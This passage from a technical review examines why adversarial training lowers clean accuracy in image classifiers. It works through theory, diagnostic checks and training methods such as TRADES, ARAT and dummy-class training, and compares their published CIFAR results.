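1. Ordinary training uses one point, (0, 0, 1), whose correct answer is 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1). The first weight is too low by 1, and the other two are right.
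2. Augmented training adds the point (1, 1, 0). Its correct answer is also 1, so it can stand for an altered version of the first point that keeps its label. The smallest weights that fit both points are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now too low by only 0.5, but the second is too high by 0.5.

The effect on clean error depends on the average square of each input in the test data. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, and the average square is 1 for the first and 9 for the second. The clean error is then 1 × 1² + 9 × 0² = 1 after ordinary training and 1 × 0.5² + 9 × 0.5² = 2.5 after augmented training. If both averages were 1, augmentation would instead reduce the error from 1 to 0.5. Augmentation does harm in the first case because training credits both inputs equally for the new point, although a mistake in the second input's weight adds nine times as much to the clean error as the same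 mistake in the first's.

For two inputs with average squares λ₁ and λ₂ and true weights θ₁ and θ₂ whose sum is positive, the extra point raises the clean error exactly when:

λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂)

In the example, this is 9 > 3. Raghunathan and colleagues extend the result to any number of inputs and extra points:

clean error before − clean error after = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

Here v is the part of the true weights recovered only with the extra points, w is the part still not recovered, and Σ is the matrix of average products of pairs of input features. The first term is the benefit of the extra points and is never negative, but the second can be negative and large enough to outweigh it. In the example, v = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and w = (0.5, −0.5, 0), so the terms are 2.5 and −4, and the error rises by 1.5.

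If the training points cover every direction, w is zero and the extra points cannot raise the clean error. Under this explanation, the loss of clean accuracy should therefore shrink as the dataset grows. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as they added labelled images. The explanation also supports using robust self-training, which adds unlabelled images and labels them with an ordinarily trained model.

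Tsipras and colleagues report an apparently opposite trend. With few training images, adversarial training sometimes gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training, especially on MNIST, and it gave lower clean accuracy only as the dataset grew. Both observations could be correct. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Min and colleagues that, for small perturbations in a simple model, the gap first widens with more data and then closes. The CIFAR-10 training set has only 50,000 images, so experiments on it cannot show whether the gap would ever reach zero.

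Raghunathan and colleagues also trained networks to withstand rotations and shifts. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.6% to 95.0%. Making a network insensitive to a change therefore does not by itself lower clean accuracy. The effect depends on the change, and small rotations are common in ordinary photographs, unlike PGD perturbations.

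### Training methods that fall short

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, attribute the loss of clean accuracy to current training methods. They first measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. If two images from different classes differ by 2ε or less in every pixel value, an attacker who can change each value by up to ε could turn both into the same image, and no classifier could be right about both.

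| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8/255. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with a few broad classes. Yang and colleagues left out a handful of noisy images and duplicates, including three of SVHN's 73,257 training images, and all the remaining distances exceed 2ε.

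A perfect robust classifier provably exists for any classes that lie at least 2r apart, as long as the attack radius ε is smaller than r. The classifier measures the distance from an image to each class and picks the nearest. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, the image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the prediction does not change.

The proof has limits, some of which Yang and colleagues point out. They measured only samples, but the full distributions may contain closer pairs. Building the classifier in the proof also requires every possible image of each class, not just the training images. The theorem shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not that any method could learn it from 50,000 examples.

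Separation in a sample is also a weak test, because the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues would pass it even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on those data. Among 50,000 examples with the settings used above, the closest two from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, far more than the attack budget of 0.08. With thousands of features, almost any two examples lie far apart, even two from the same class. The measurements therefore rule out the crudest conflict, in which an attacker could turn one image in the dataset into another, but not the subtler conflict over weak features.

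Accuracy on the training set gives stronger evidence for this explanation. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues obtained the following results, with ten-step PGD for robust accuracy:

| Training | Clean, training set | Clean, test set | Robust, training set | Robust, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10.30 points on the test set but by only 0.16 points on the training set. The network classified almost all of its training images correctly, with and without perturbations, but this accuracy did not generalize to new images.

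Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to reduce overfitting. It raised the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network from 83.51% to 85.20% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.68% to 93.05% on SVHN. Robust accuracy rose from 54.17% to 57.90% on SVHN but fell from 43.51% to 43.07% on CIFAR-10. Dropout also improved vanilla networks, so the fair comparison is between vanilla and adversarially trained networks that both use it. Dropout reduced the gap in clean accuracy between them from 10.30 to 8.67 points on CIFAR-10 and from 4.17 to 3.61 on SVHN, which leaves most of the loss in place.

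A shortage of data would explain these results equally well, since it also produces high training accuracy and low test accuracy. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the methods are at fault, a better loss or architecture should recover the lost accuracy without more images.

### Perturbations that change the true label

Adversarial training assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes the correct label. If some do, the training forces the network to ignore differences that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the resulting mistakes invariance-based adversarial examples. A change within the budget alters what a person sees, but the network's prediction stays the same. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a robust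 network still classifies it as a 3.

They made such images from MNIST digits, some with an algorithm and some by hand in an image editor, and showed them to 40 people. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new label.

| Budget (ℓ∞) | Algorithm | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Yang and colleagues found that the two closest MNIST training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart. The classes are therefore separated by more than 2ε at the common budget of ε = 0.3, but not at ε = 0.4, where 2ε is 0.8.

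Robust networks did worse on these images than undefended ones. On the algorithm's successful examples at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network matched people's labels 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at the same budget never did. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network whose developers had proved that it keeps at least 87% accuracy on the test set at a budget of 0.4. The proof is correct, but it measures accuracy against the original labels. On the handmade images, the network matched people's labels only 12% of the time.

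Yet all of these networks had 99% accuracy on clean digits. MNIST contains only centred, upright digits, and its test set has few or no borderline images like the ones Tramèr and colleagues made. They argue that such datasets contain overly robust features, which predict the label within the dataset but not in general. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST but would be a poor guide to handwriting elsewhere. Too much invariance can therefore do harm without lowering measured clean accuracy, which falls only if the test set contains images that differ in ways the network has learned to ignore.

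Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that perturbations start to change the labels of colour photographs only at larger budgets than most researchers use. A perturbation of 25/255 can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images, and one of 16/255 can make an ImageNet cat look like a patterned shower curtain. The usual budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Yet adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 even at much smaller budgets. In the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, accuracy dropped from 92.20% to 89.64% at 2/255 and to 86.54% at 4/255. Perturbations that small seem unlikely to alter what an image shows.

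A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that fully matches human judgement is as hard as the classification task itself. Setting the budget separately for each image is more realistic, since some images lie closer to another class than others do. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks on rotated and shifted digits. These networks agreed with people more often, though those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

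### Theory from 2026

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse how the size of the perturbation affects a simplified vision transformer, with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. A transformer divides an image into patches, and attention decides how much weight each patch receives. In their artificial images, one patch contains a signal of strength ‖μ‖ that identifies the class, and the others contain only noise. The attacker can change each patch by up to τ. They find three regimes:

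1. If τ is small, at most about ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width, training proceeds much as it would on clean images, and the network learns to attend to the signal.
2. If τ is larger but still below about ‖μ‖, the perturbations cancel out what the attention layer would learn. It weights all patches almost equally, and the transformer behaves like a linear model.
3. If τ is larger still, the network makes many errors on new images.

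In the first two regimes, given enough data and a strong enough signal, they prove these limits:

clean error ≤ exp(−C × d × SNR²)

robust error ≤ exp(−C × d × SNR² × (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

Here C is a constant, d is the number of values in a patch, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. If τ is half of ‖μ‖, the exponent for robust error is a quarter of the one for clean error. With the same C in both, an upper bound of 0.01% on clean error would correspond to an upper bound of 10% on robust error.

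The limit on clean error does not contain τ, so in these regimes clean accuracy can stay high at any budget, but the linear regime requires a stronger signal or more training images. This agrees with the view that a shortage of data causes the loss of clean accuracy. The result cannot rule out a conflict between clean accuracy and robustness in real images, because Zhang and colleagues gave their images a signal that is both fully predictive and robust, and no useful fragile features.

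Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, raised the clean accuracy of a vanilla network and examined what happened to its robustness. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of constant pixels between the real ones, which raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%. Accuracy was zero when they attacked the enlarged images with PGD, but recovered to 88.11% when they reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack. They conclude that the network gained accuracy by becoming extremely sensitive to the inserted pixels.

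The experiment says little about the cost of adversarial training. The ordinary ResNet-18 already had only 0.07% accuracy under PGD, so it had almost no robustness to lose, and Bai and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained network. The recovery to 88.11% is not real robustness either, because the attack wasted much of its effort on pixels that were about to be reset. An adaptive attack would change only the real pixels. Two of their own results point the same way:

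- A different ten-step attack reduced accuracy after the reset to 60.02%, although twenty-step PGD left it at 88.11%.
- When they inserted fewer constant pixels, so that the spacing matched the step of the network's first layer, accuracy under PGD after the reset was 0.01%, while clean accuracy was still 95.13%.

Even the gain in clean accuracy may have a simpler cause. Enlarging the images may have helped mainly because the network's first layer was too coarse for small ones. The 90.47% baseline is weak, since the vanilla ResNet-18 in the comparison by Waseda and colleagues reached 94.17% without any inserted pixels.

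Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, look for the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in the network's weights. When they adversarially trained a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10, 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. Setting those weights to zero reduced robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70% and clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. Setting a random 5% to zero reduced robust accuracy only to 39.48%. Both kinds of accuracy depend on the high-gradient weights, but the finding does not show whether changing these weights to improve one lowers the other.

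### How to tell the causes apart

A practitioner can narrow down the cause of a loss with a few checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Search for conflicting neighbours.** Find pairs of training images that have different labels and differ by no more than 2ε in every pixel. These are often duplicates or labelling errors, and no classifier can be robust on both. Finding none proves little, for the reasons given above.
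2. **Compare the loss on training and test images.** If clean accuracy falls mainly on the test set, as on CIFAR-10, the network is failing to generalize, and more data or regularization may help. If it also falls on the training set, the network may be too small, the training too short or the budget too large. On Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues found a loss of 3.14 points on the test set and 1.50 on the training set. High training accuracy does not rule out a conflict, because a large network can memorize its training images.
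3. **Ask people to label perturbed images.** Include edits designed to change the class, since ordinary PGD perturbations of a vanilla network rarely look like anything. If people agree on new labels for images within the budget, reduce it, at least for the affected classes.
4. **Vary the budget.** Train at several values of ε, such as 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. A loss that appears only at large budgets suggests that the perturbations are changing labels. A loss that begins at the smallest ones needs another explanation.
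5. **Regularize both models.** Add dropout or another regularizer to the robust model and to its vanilla baseline. If the gap narrows and robust accuracy holds up, the training method was at least partly responsible.
6. **Vary the amount of data.** Train robust and vanilla models on a quarter, half and all of the images, with several seeds. A gap that keeps narrowing points to a shortage of data. A gap that levels off suggests a conflict, but a widening gap is ambiguous, since it may narrow again with more data than is available.

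Repeating the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on a new dataset can also show whether it contains useful fragile features. If a network trained on the relabelled images does no better than guessing on real ones, a conflict over such features is a less likely cause. If it does well, a conflict is possible, and the test with varying amounts of data is worth running.

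## Choosing the loss function and the perturbations

A developer can change four things in the training loop without collecting new images: how much clean loss to mix in, how to penalize disagreement between the clean and perturbed outputs, how strong to make the perturbations, and which images to perturb. Most methods that adjust these choices raise clean accuracy, but fewer do so without lowering robust accuracy. The difference is easy to miss because any weaker defence also has higher clean accuracy.

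The usual baseline is Mądry's method, which later papers call PGD-AT. The usual test is AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, and "robust accuracy" means accuracy on that test unless another attack is named.

### How much clean loss to mix in

The simplest control is α, the weight of the clean loss in hybrid training. Raising α increases clean accuracy, but when Tsipras and colleagues filled half of each batch with clean images, robustness fell by about as much as clean accuracy rose.

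Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, argue that the problem is averaging the clean and adversarial losses. When the two losses' gradients with respect to the weights point in opposing directions, a step that lowers one loss tends to raise the other. This is called gradient conflict. Xue and colleagues measure it by multiplying the gradients' lengths by one minus the cosine of the angle between them. They prove that, for small perturbation budgets ε, an upper bound on this quantity grows with ε².

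Their method, CA-AT, replaces the average with a projection. Let g_c be the clean gradient, g_a the adversarial gradient, φ the cosine of the angle between them, and γ a threshold such as 0.8:

- If φ is above γ, the gradients already agree, and CA-AT uses g_c alone.
- Otherwise it uses g_a + k × g_c, with k just large enough that the cosine between the result and g_c equals γ.

The formula for k is ‖g_a‖(γ√(1 − φ²) − φ√(1 − γ²)) / (‖g_c‖√(1 − γ²)). Suppose g_c = (1, 0) and g_a = (−0.6, 0.8), so φ = −0.6. With γ = 0.8, k is 1.67 and the combined gradient is (1.07, 0.80). A plain average of g_c and g_a would be (0.2, 0.4).

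In this example, a small step against the average gradient lowers both losses equally. A small step against CA-AT's gradient lowers the clean loss but leaves the adversarial loss unchanged, because (1.07, 0.80) is perpendicular to g_a. If the angle between the two gradients were larger, the step would raise the adversarial loss. CA-AT therefore goes beyond resolving the conflict and gives priority to the clean loss, as Xue and colleagues intend, so one would expect it to raise clean accuracy and reduce robustness.

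Their results fit that expectation when robustness is measured with AutoAttack instead of PGD. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, CA-AT at γ = 0.8 reached 86.59% clean accuracy, against 82.39% for hybrid training with equal weights. Its accuracy under PGD was 74.42%, against 47.03% for the hybrid baseline, but under AutoAttack it was only 35.17%. Raising γ to 0.9 increased clean accuracy to 90.09% and reduced robust accuracy to 24.72%. Xue and colleagues don't report the baseline's accuracy under AutoAttack, but it was probably below 40%, since it was only 39.96% under Auto-PGD.

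A drop of 39 points between PGD and AutoAttack suggests gradient masking, as does the fact that CA-AT still scored 70.33% under PGD with a budget of 32/255, four times what the network trained on. Xue and colleagues ran the gradient-free Square Attack to rule out masking, and CA-AT again did better than hybrid training. But a network with no adversarial training kept 70.3% accuracy in the same test, so the attack was too weak to settle whether CA-AT masks gradients.

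### TRADES: penalizing disagreement

TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), also puts a loss on clean images, but it changes what the perturbed images are for. It starts from a way of splitting robust error, the share of test inputs that an attacker can get misclassified within the budget. An image can end up in that share in two ways. Either the network gets it wrong with no perturbation at all, or the network gets it right and some allowed perturbation changes the answer. No image belongs to both groups, so:

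robust error = clean error + boundary error

The second group's error is called boundary error because these images are correctly classified but lie within ε of the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the slides by Waseda and colleagues had 82.45% clean and 50.04% robust accuracy. Its 49.96% robust error is therefore the sum of 17.55% clean error and 32.41% boundary error.

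Neither error can be trained on directly, because a count of mistakes jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient. For the clean error, TRADES substitutes the ordinary cross-entropy loss on clean images. The boundary error takes one more step. If the network is right before the perturbation and wrong after it, then its two answers must differ. The boundary error is therefore no larger than the share of images on which an attacker can make the two answers differ, and that share does not depend on the label. TRADES measures the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are equal and grows as they separate:

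TRADES loss = cross-entropy(p(x), y) + β × max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for image x, and KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p_i × ln(p_i / q_i) over the classes. The attack used during training searches for the δ that most increases this divergence, whereas the attack in PGD-AT tries to increase the cross-entropy. A larger β improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

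In a two-class example where the first class is correct, the network outputs probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for the clean image and (0.6, 0.4) for the perturbed one, and β = 6.

1. The clean loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105.
2. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226.
3. The penalty is 6 × 0.226 = 1.358.
4. The total is 0.105 + 1.358 = 1.463.

The penalty makes up 93% of the total even though the network classifies both images correctly. Training can reduce the penalty by making the perturbed output more confident or the clean output less confident. If the perturbed output changes to (0.8, 0.2), the total falls to 0.326. If instead the clean output drops to (0.7, 0.3) and the perturbed output stays at (0.6, 0.4), the total falls to 0.486, although the prediction for the perturbed image has not improved.

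Clean accuracy is lost through the second route, which lowers the total loss only when β is large enough. At β = 1, the same drop in confidence would raise the total loss from 0.332 to 0.378, so training would discourage it. In this example, the drop lowers the total loss once β exceeds about 1.23, far below the usual 6.

Experiments show the expected tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues trained several methods with the same settings, three times each. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, PGD-AT reached 82.92% clean and 46.74% robust accuracy, while TRADES at β = 6 reached 79.67% and 47.62%, a loss of 3.25 points of clean accuracy for a gain of 0.88 points of robust accuracy. But on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, TRADES raised the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 47.79% to 51.14% and left robust accuracy unchanged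 at 20.0%.

One weakness of the penalty is that it pulls the two outputs together even when the clean answer is wrong. MART, a successor to TRADES, multiplies the penalty by one minus the probability of the correct class, so well-classified images add little to it. In the two-class example, that factor is 0.1. MART also drops the clean loss and trains on the labels of perturbed images. In the same tests, MART had the best accuracy of the three under ten-step PGD, 53.61%, and the worst under AutoAttack, 46.70%. Its clean accuracy fell to 77.93%.

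### Moving only the perturbed side

Waseda and colleagues propose asymmetric representation-regularized adversarial training (ARAT), which compares representations, the lists of numbers that layers inside the network pass on, whereas TRADES compares final outputs. An ordinary penalty on the distance between two representations pulls each towards the other. If a clean image has the value 1 in some position and its perturbed version has 3, the penalty pushes both towards 2. Lowering the 3 reduces the attacker's influence, but raising the 1 corrupts a representation that was fine. ARAT is meant to prevent this second effect.

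ARAT keeps the first pull and deletes the second with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the clean representation as a constant when computing gradients. It has two further parts:

- Clean and perturbed images pass through separate batch normalization layers during training, so that neither is normalized by the statistics of the mixture. At test time every image uses the layers for perturbed images, and no one has to decide which kind an image is.
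- A small predictor network maps the perturbed representation to the clean one before the comparison, which smooths training.

Waseda and colleagues tested the first two components separately on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the gradients of the classification losses and the distance penalty on the ResNet-18. A value near zero means that reducing the classification losses does little to reduce the penalty, and vice versa.

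| Components | ResNet-18, clean / robust | WideResNet-34-10, clean / robust | Gradient similarity, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.93 / 46.50 | 86.25 / 41.17 | 0.06 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47 / 45.21 | 86.60 / 42.04 | 0.68 |
| Separate normalization | 84.35 / 47.96 | 87.13 / 47.31 | 0.14 |
| Both | 85.51 / 49.30 | 88.27 / 47.98 | 0.59 |

The second row is hard to reconcile with the idea that gradient conflict causes the loss of clean accuracy. The stop-gradient removed most of the conflict on the ResNet-18, yet both accuracies fell. Separate normalization raised both, even though much of the conflict remained. On the larger network, it also accounts for nearly all of the gain in robustness. Waseda and colleagues explain that the stop-gradient lets clean and perturbed representations drift further apart, which makes shared normalization work worse, so the stop-gradient helps only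 once the normalization layers are separate. That is plausible, but it means that low gradient conflict is a poor predictor of whether a method works.

The complete ARAT method averaged 87.82% clean and 49.02% robust accuracy over five runs on the ResNet-18. The PGD-AT baseline in the same paper had 83.77% and 42.42%, so ARAT appears to add 4.05 and 6.60 points. But this baseline is weak. Wang and colleagues obtained 46.74% robust accuracy from PGD-AT on the same architecture, and 42.42% is almost exactly what Li and Spratling measured on a similar network at the end of training, after overfitting had begun. Compared with the stronger baseline, ARAT gains only 2.28 points in robust accuracy but 4.90 in clean accuracy.

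On CIFAR-100, ARAT reached 67.51% clean and 23.38% robust accuracy, compared with 56.56% and 25.02% for PGD-AT as trained by Wang and colleagues. Gaining about 11 points of clean accuracy for a loss of 1.6 points of robust accuracy is a good tradeoff for most users.

The same changes help TRADES. An asymmetric version raised clean accuracy on the ResNet-18 from 81.25% to 85.62%, while robust accuracy barely changed, from 48.54% to 48.58%. Removing only the stop-gradient reduced clean accuracy to 82.13%, and removing only the separate normalization reduced it to 80.90%, so here too neither change works alone. The asymmetric version also adds a classification loss on perturbed images, so it differs from ordinary TRADES in more than symmetry.

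ARAT sets the weights of the clean and adversarial losses automatically. The weight of the adversarial loss is the network's clean training accuracy in the previous pass through the data, and the clean loss gets the remainder. Other tests on the ResNet-18 used fixed weights. Starting from equal weights, cutting the weight of the clean loss to a tenth lowered clean accuracy by 1.36 points and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 0.52. Cutting the weight of the adversarial loss to a tenth lowered accuracy under PGD by 5.02 points and raised clean accuracy by only 0.17, so beyond some level, extra emphasis on clean images barely improves clean accuracy.

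ARAT is limited in practice because it needs batch normalization, which most transformers do not use. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether separate copies of the transformer's own normalization layers would work as well.

### How strong to make the perturbations

The perturbation budget used in training can differ from the one used in testing. Waseda and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at four budgets and tested each model at 8/255. They used TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also perturbs the network's weights during training to make the solution less fragile.

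| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.88% | 55.35% |
| 6/255 | 86.79% | 53.92% |
| 5/255 | 87.76% | 52.63% |
| 4/255 | 89.36% | 50.67% |

Halving the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 4/255 raised clean accuracy by 4.48 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.68 points. The first reduction, from 8/255 to 6/255, lost the least robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained, at 0.75 points. The last, from 5/255 to 4/255, lost 1.23 points. Random seeds could partly explain differences of this size, but the general pattern is clear, and a developer can use it without writing new code.

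*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced friendly adversarial training, which adapts the attack's strength to each image instead of using a single budget for all of them. Standard PGD keeps increasing the loss after the network has misclassified the image, which can push the image deep into another class. The friendly version stops at the misclassification or a few steps later, so only images that are hard to fool get the full attack.

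Figures collected by Waseda and colleagues put friendly training of a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at 89.34% clean and 43.05% robust accuracy. Their own PGD-AT run on that architecture gave 86.06% and 46.26%. Friendly training thus gained 3.28 points of clean accuracy and lost 3.21 points of robust accuracy, so the sum of the two barely changed. It compares less well with TRADES with AWP at 4/255, which in the table above had the same clean accuracy and 7.6 points more robust accuracy, though part of that lead must come from AWP.

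Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) introduced helper-based adversarial training in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*. They argued that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further from the images than the budget requires, at least in the directions that attacks use, and that this excess reduces clean accuracy. To limit how far the network extends the original class, they add a third image, the helper, to each pair of clean and perturbed images. The helper lies in the same direction from the clean image as the perturbed one, but twice as far away. Its label is the wrong class that a model trained without adversarial examples assigns to the perturbed image.

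On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues list helper-based training at 59.19% clean and 23.75% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is 2.63 points above their PGD-AT baseline, and robust accuracy is 1.27 points below it. This is a better trade-off than friendly training gives on CIFAR-10, but it still loses some robustness.

Perturbation budgets can also vary by class. In *Improving Adversarial Training from the Perspective of Class-Flipping Distribution*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) find the wrong class that images of each class most often flip to. They aim the training attack at that class and scale the budget by the share of images that flip to it. This could help when clean accuracy drops mainly on a few easily confused classes.

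### Which images to perturb

Images close to the decision boundary are the hardest to defend, and researchers disagree about how to train on them. GAIRAT and MAIL, two methods from 2021, give them more weight in the loss. Friendly and helper-based training require less robustness on these images, as does MMA, a 2020 method that adapts the perturbation budget to each image's distance from the boundary.

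Published results do not support giving some training examples extra weight. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, Wang and colleagues list GAIRAT at 78.70% clean and 37.70% robust accuracy, and MAIL at 79.50% and 39.60%. Li and Spratling trained the same architecture with ordinary PGD-AT and got better results on both measures, with 82.50% clean and 48.21% robust accuracy. Weakening the perturbations does not guarantee a good trade-off either, since MMA has 85.50% clean accuracy but only 37.20% robust accuracy.

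Wang and colleagues looked for the effect of these images more directly in *Robust Alignment*, published in April 2026. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT and sorted the correctly classified training images with a weak attack, at a tenth of the normal budget. An image that this attack could flip, with a change of at most 0.8/255, counted as a boundary image. They then retrained the network in two ways:

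- When they cut the perturbation of boundary images to 0.8/255, or to zero, robustness hardly changed. The small perturbation also improved clean accuracy.
- When they did the same to the other correctly classified images, robustness fell sharply.

Wang and colleagues conclude that full-strength perturbations of boundary images act as noise. The network bends its decision boundary around them without learning a usable pattern, so it makes mistakes on new clean images. A simpler explanation also fits the experiment. An image that falls to a change of 0.8/255 has little chance of withstanding one ten times as large, however the network trains on it, so trying to defend it is mostly wasted effort. Under either explanation, it makes sense to use smaller perturbations on boundary images and keep the full budget for the rest.

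Their method, RAAT, combines this rule with a new penalty. It makes two random variants of each image by cropping and flipping, and attacks both. It then blends the two perturbed images and penalizes any difference between the network's output for the blend and the same blend of its outputs for the two clean variants. If the clean outputs are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the output for an equal blend of the perturbed images should be (0.85, 0.15). The aim is to make the network's internal response change in proportion to the input as long as the predicted class stays the same, whereas the aim in TRADES is no change at all.

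On the ResNet-18, RAAT reached 83.69% clean and 47.94% robust accuracy, against 82.92% and 46.74% for PGD-AT. Improving both at once is rare, but the gains are small, at 0.77 and 1.20 points. On a WideResNet-28-10, they were 0.05 and 0.80 points. The new penalty may not account for all of the improvement, because a 2022 method by Tack and colleagues reached 83.42% and 47.72% in the same tests by penalizing disagreement between the perturbed versions of two random variants. RAAT beat it by less than 0.3 points on each measure, which is about as much as results vary between runs.

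RPAT, an earlier method by two members of the same group, also addresses hard images. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) compared the adversarial examples that a robust network gets wrong with those it gets right. Under similar perturbations, the network's response changed less for the failures than for the successes, the opposite of what one would expect. They infer that adversarial training has learned the hard images too thoroughly and made the decision boundary needlessly complicated. RPAT therefore encourages the network's response to change smoothly as the perturbation grows, whereas standard adversarial training tries to keep it constant.

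The measured benefit of RPAT is small. Wang and colleagues list results on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, where RPAT has 82.27% clean accuracy and 50.75% robust accuracy. ReBAT, a 2023 method, has 82.09% and 50.72%. PGD-AT with weight averaging, which averages the network's weights from many points in training, has 83.50% and 49.89%. Compared with that baseline, RPAT's clean accuracy is 1.23 points lower and its robust accuracy is 0.86 points higher.

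### Letting perturbed images have their own classes

All of these methods train the network to put an image and its perturbed version in the same class. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) question this goal in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*. They attacked four robust networks, each trained with a different method, and found that for more than 80% of the test images, either all four withstood the attack or all four failed. Up to 40% of the perturbed images fooled all four. They took this as a sign that the shared goal was too strict.

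Their alternative, DUCAT, doubles the number of classes by giving each real class a dummy partner, so a CIFAR-10 network has twenty outputs, including "cat" and "dummy cat". The network is trained to favour the real class for clean images and the dummy for perturbed ones. The labels are soft, with some weight on both classes in the pair, because a version with hard labels had very high accuracy under PGD but very low accuracy under AutoAttack. When the trained network predicts "dummy cat", the system reports "cat".

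Adding dummy classes to PGD-AT raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy when the attack accounts for the dummy classes. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the published result was a rise in clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and in robust accuracy from 46.74% to 58.61%. That robust accuracy was measured with a standard attack, which tries only to push the image out of its true class. The image can easily land in the dummy class, which is mapped back to the true class. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses an adaptive attack that pushes the image away from both classes, which cut robust accuracy to 29.52%, well below that of plain PGD-AT.

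### Which gains survive

The next table compares each method with PGD-AT on the same dataset and type of network. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, except for the dummy classes, where the adaptive attack is used because it is stronger.

| Method | Dataset and network | PGD-AT | Method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 79.67 / 47.62 | −3.25 / +0.88 |
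| Friendly training | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.06 / 46.26 | 89.34 / 43.05 | +3.28 / −3.21 |
| Helper-based training | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 59.19 / 23.75 | +2.63 / −1.27 |
| CA-AT, γ = 0.8 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 86.59 / 35.17 | +3.67 / −11.57 |
| ARAT | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 87.82 / 49.02 | +4.90 / +2.28 |
| RPAT | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 83.50 / 49.89 (averaged weights) | 82.27 / 50.75 | −1.23 / +0.86 |
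| Dummy classes | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 88.81 / 29.52 | +5.89 / −17.22 |
| Robust Alignment (RAAT) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.69 / 47.94 | +0.77 / +1.20 |

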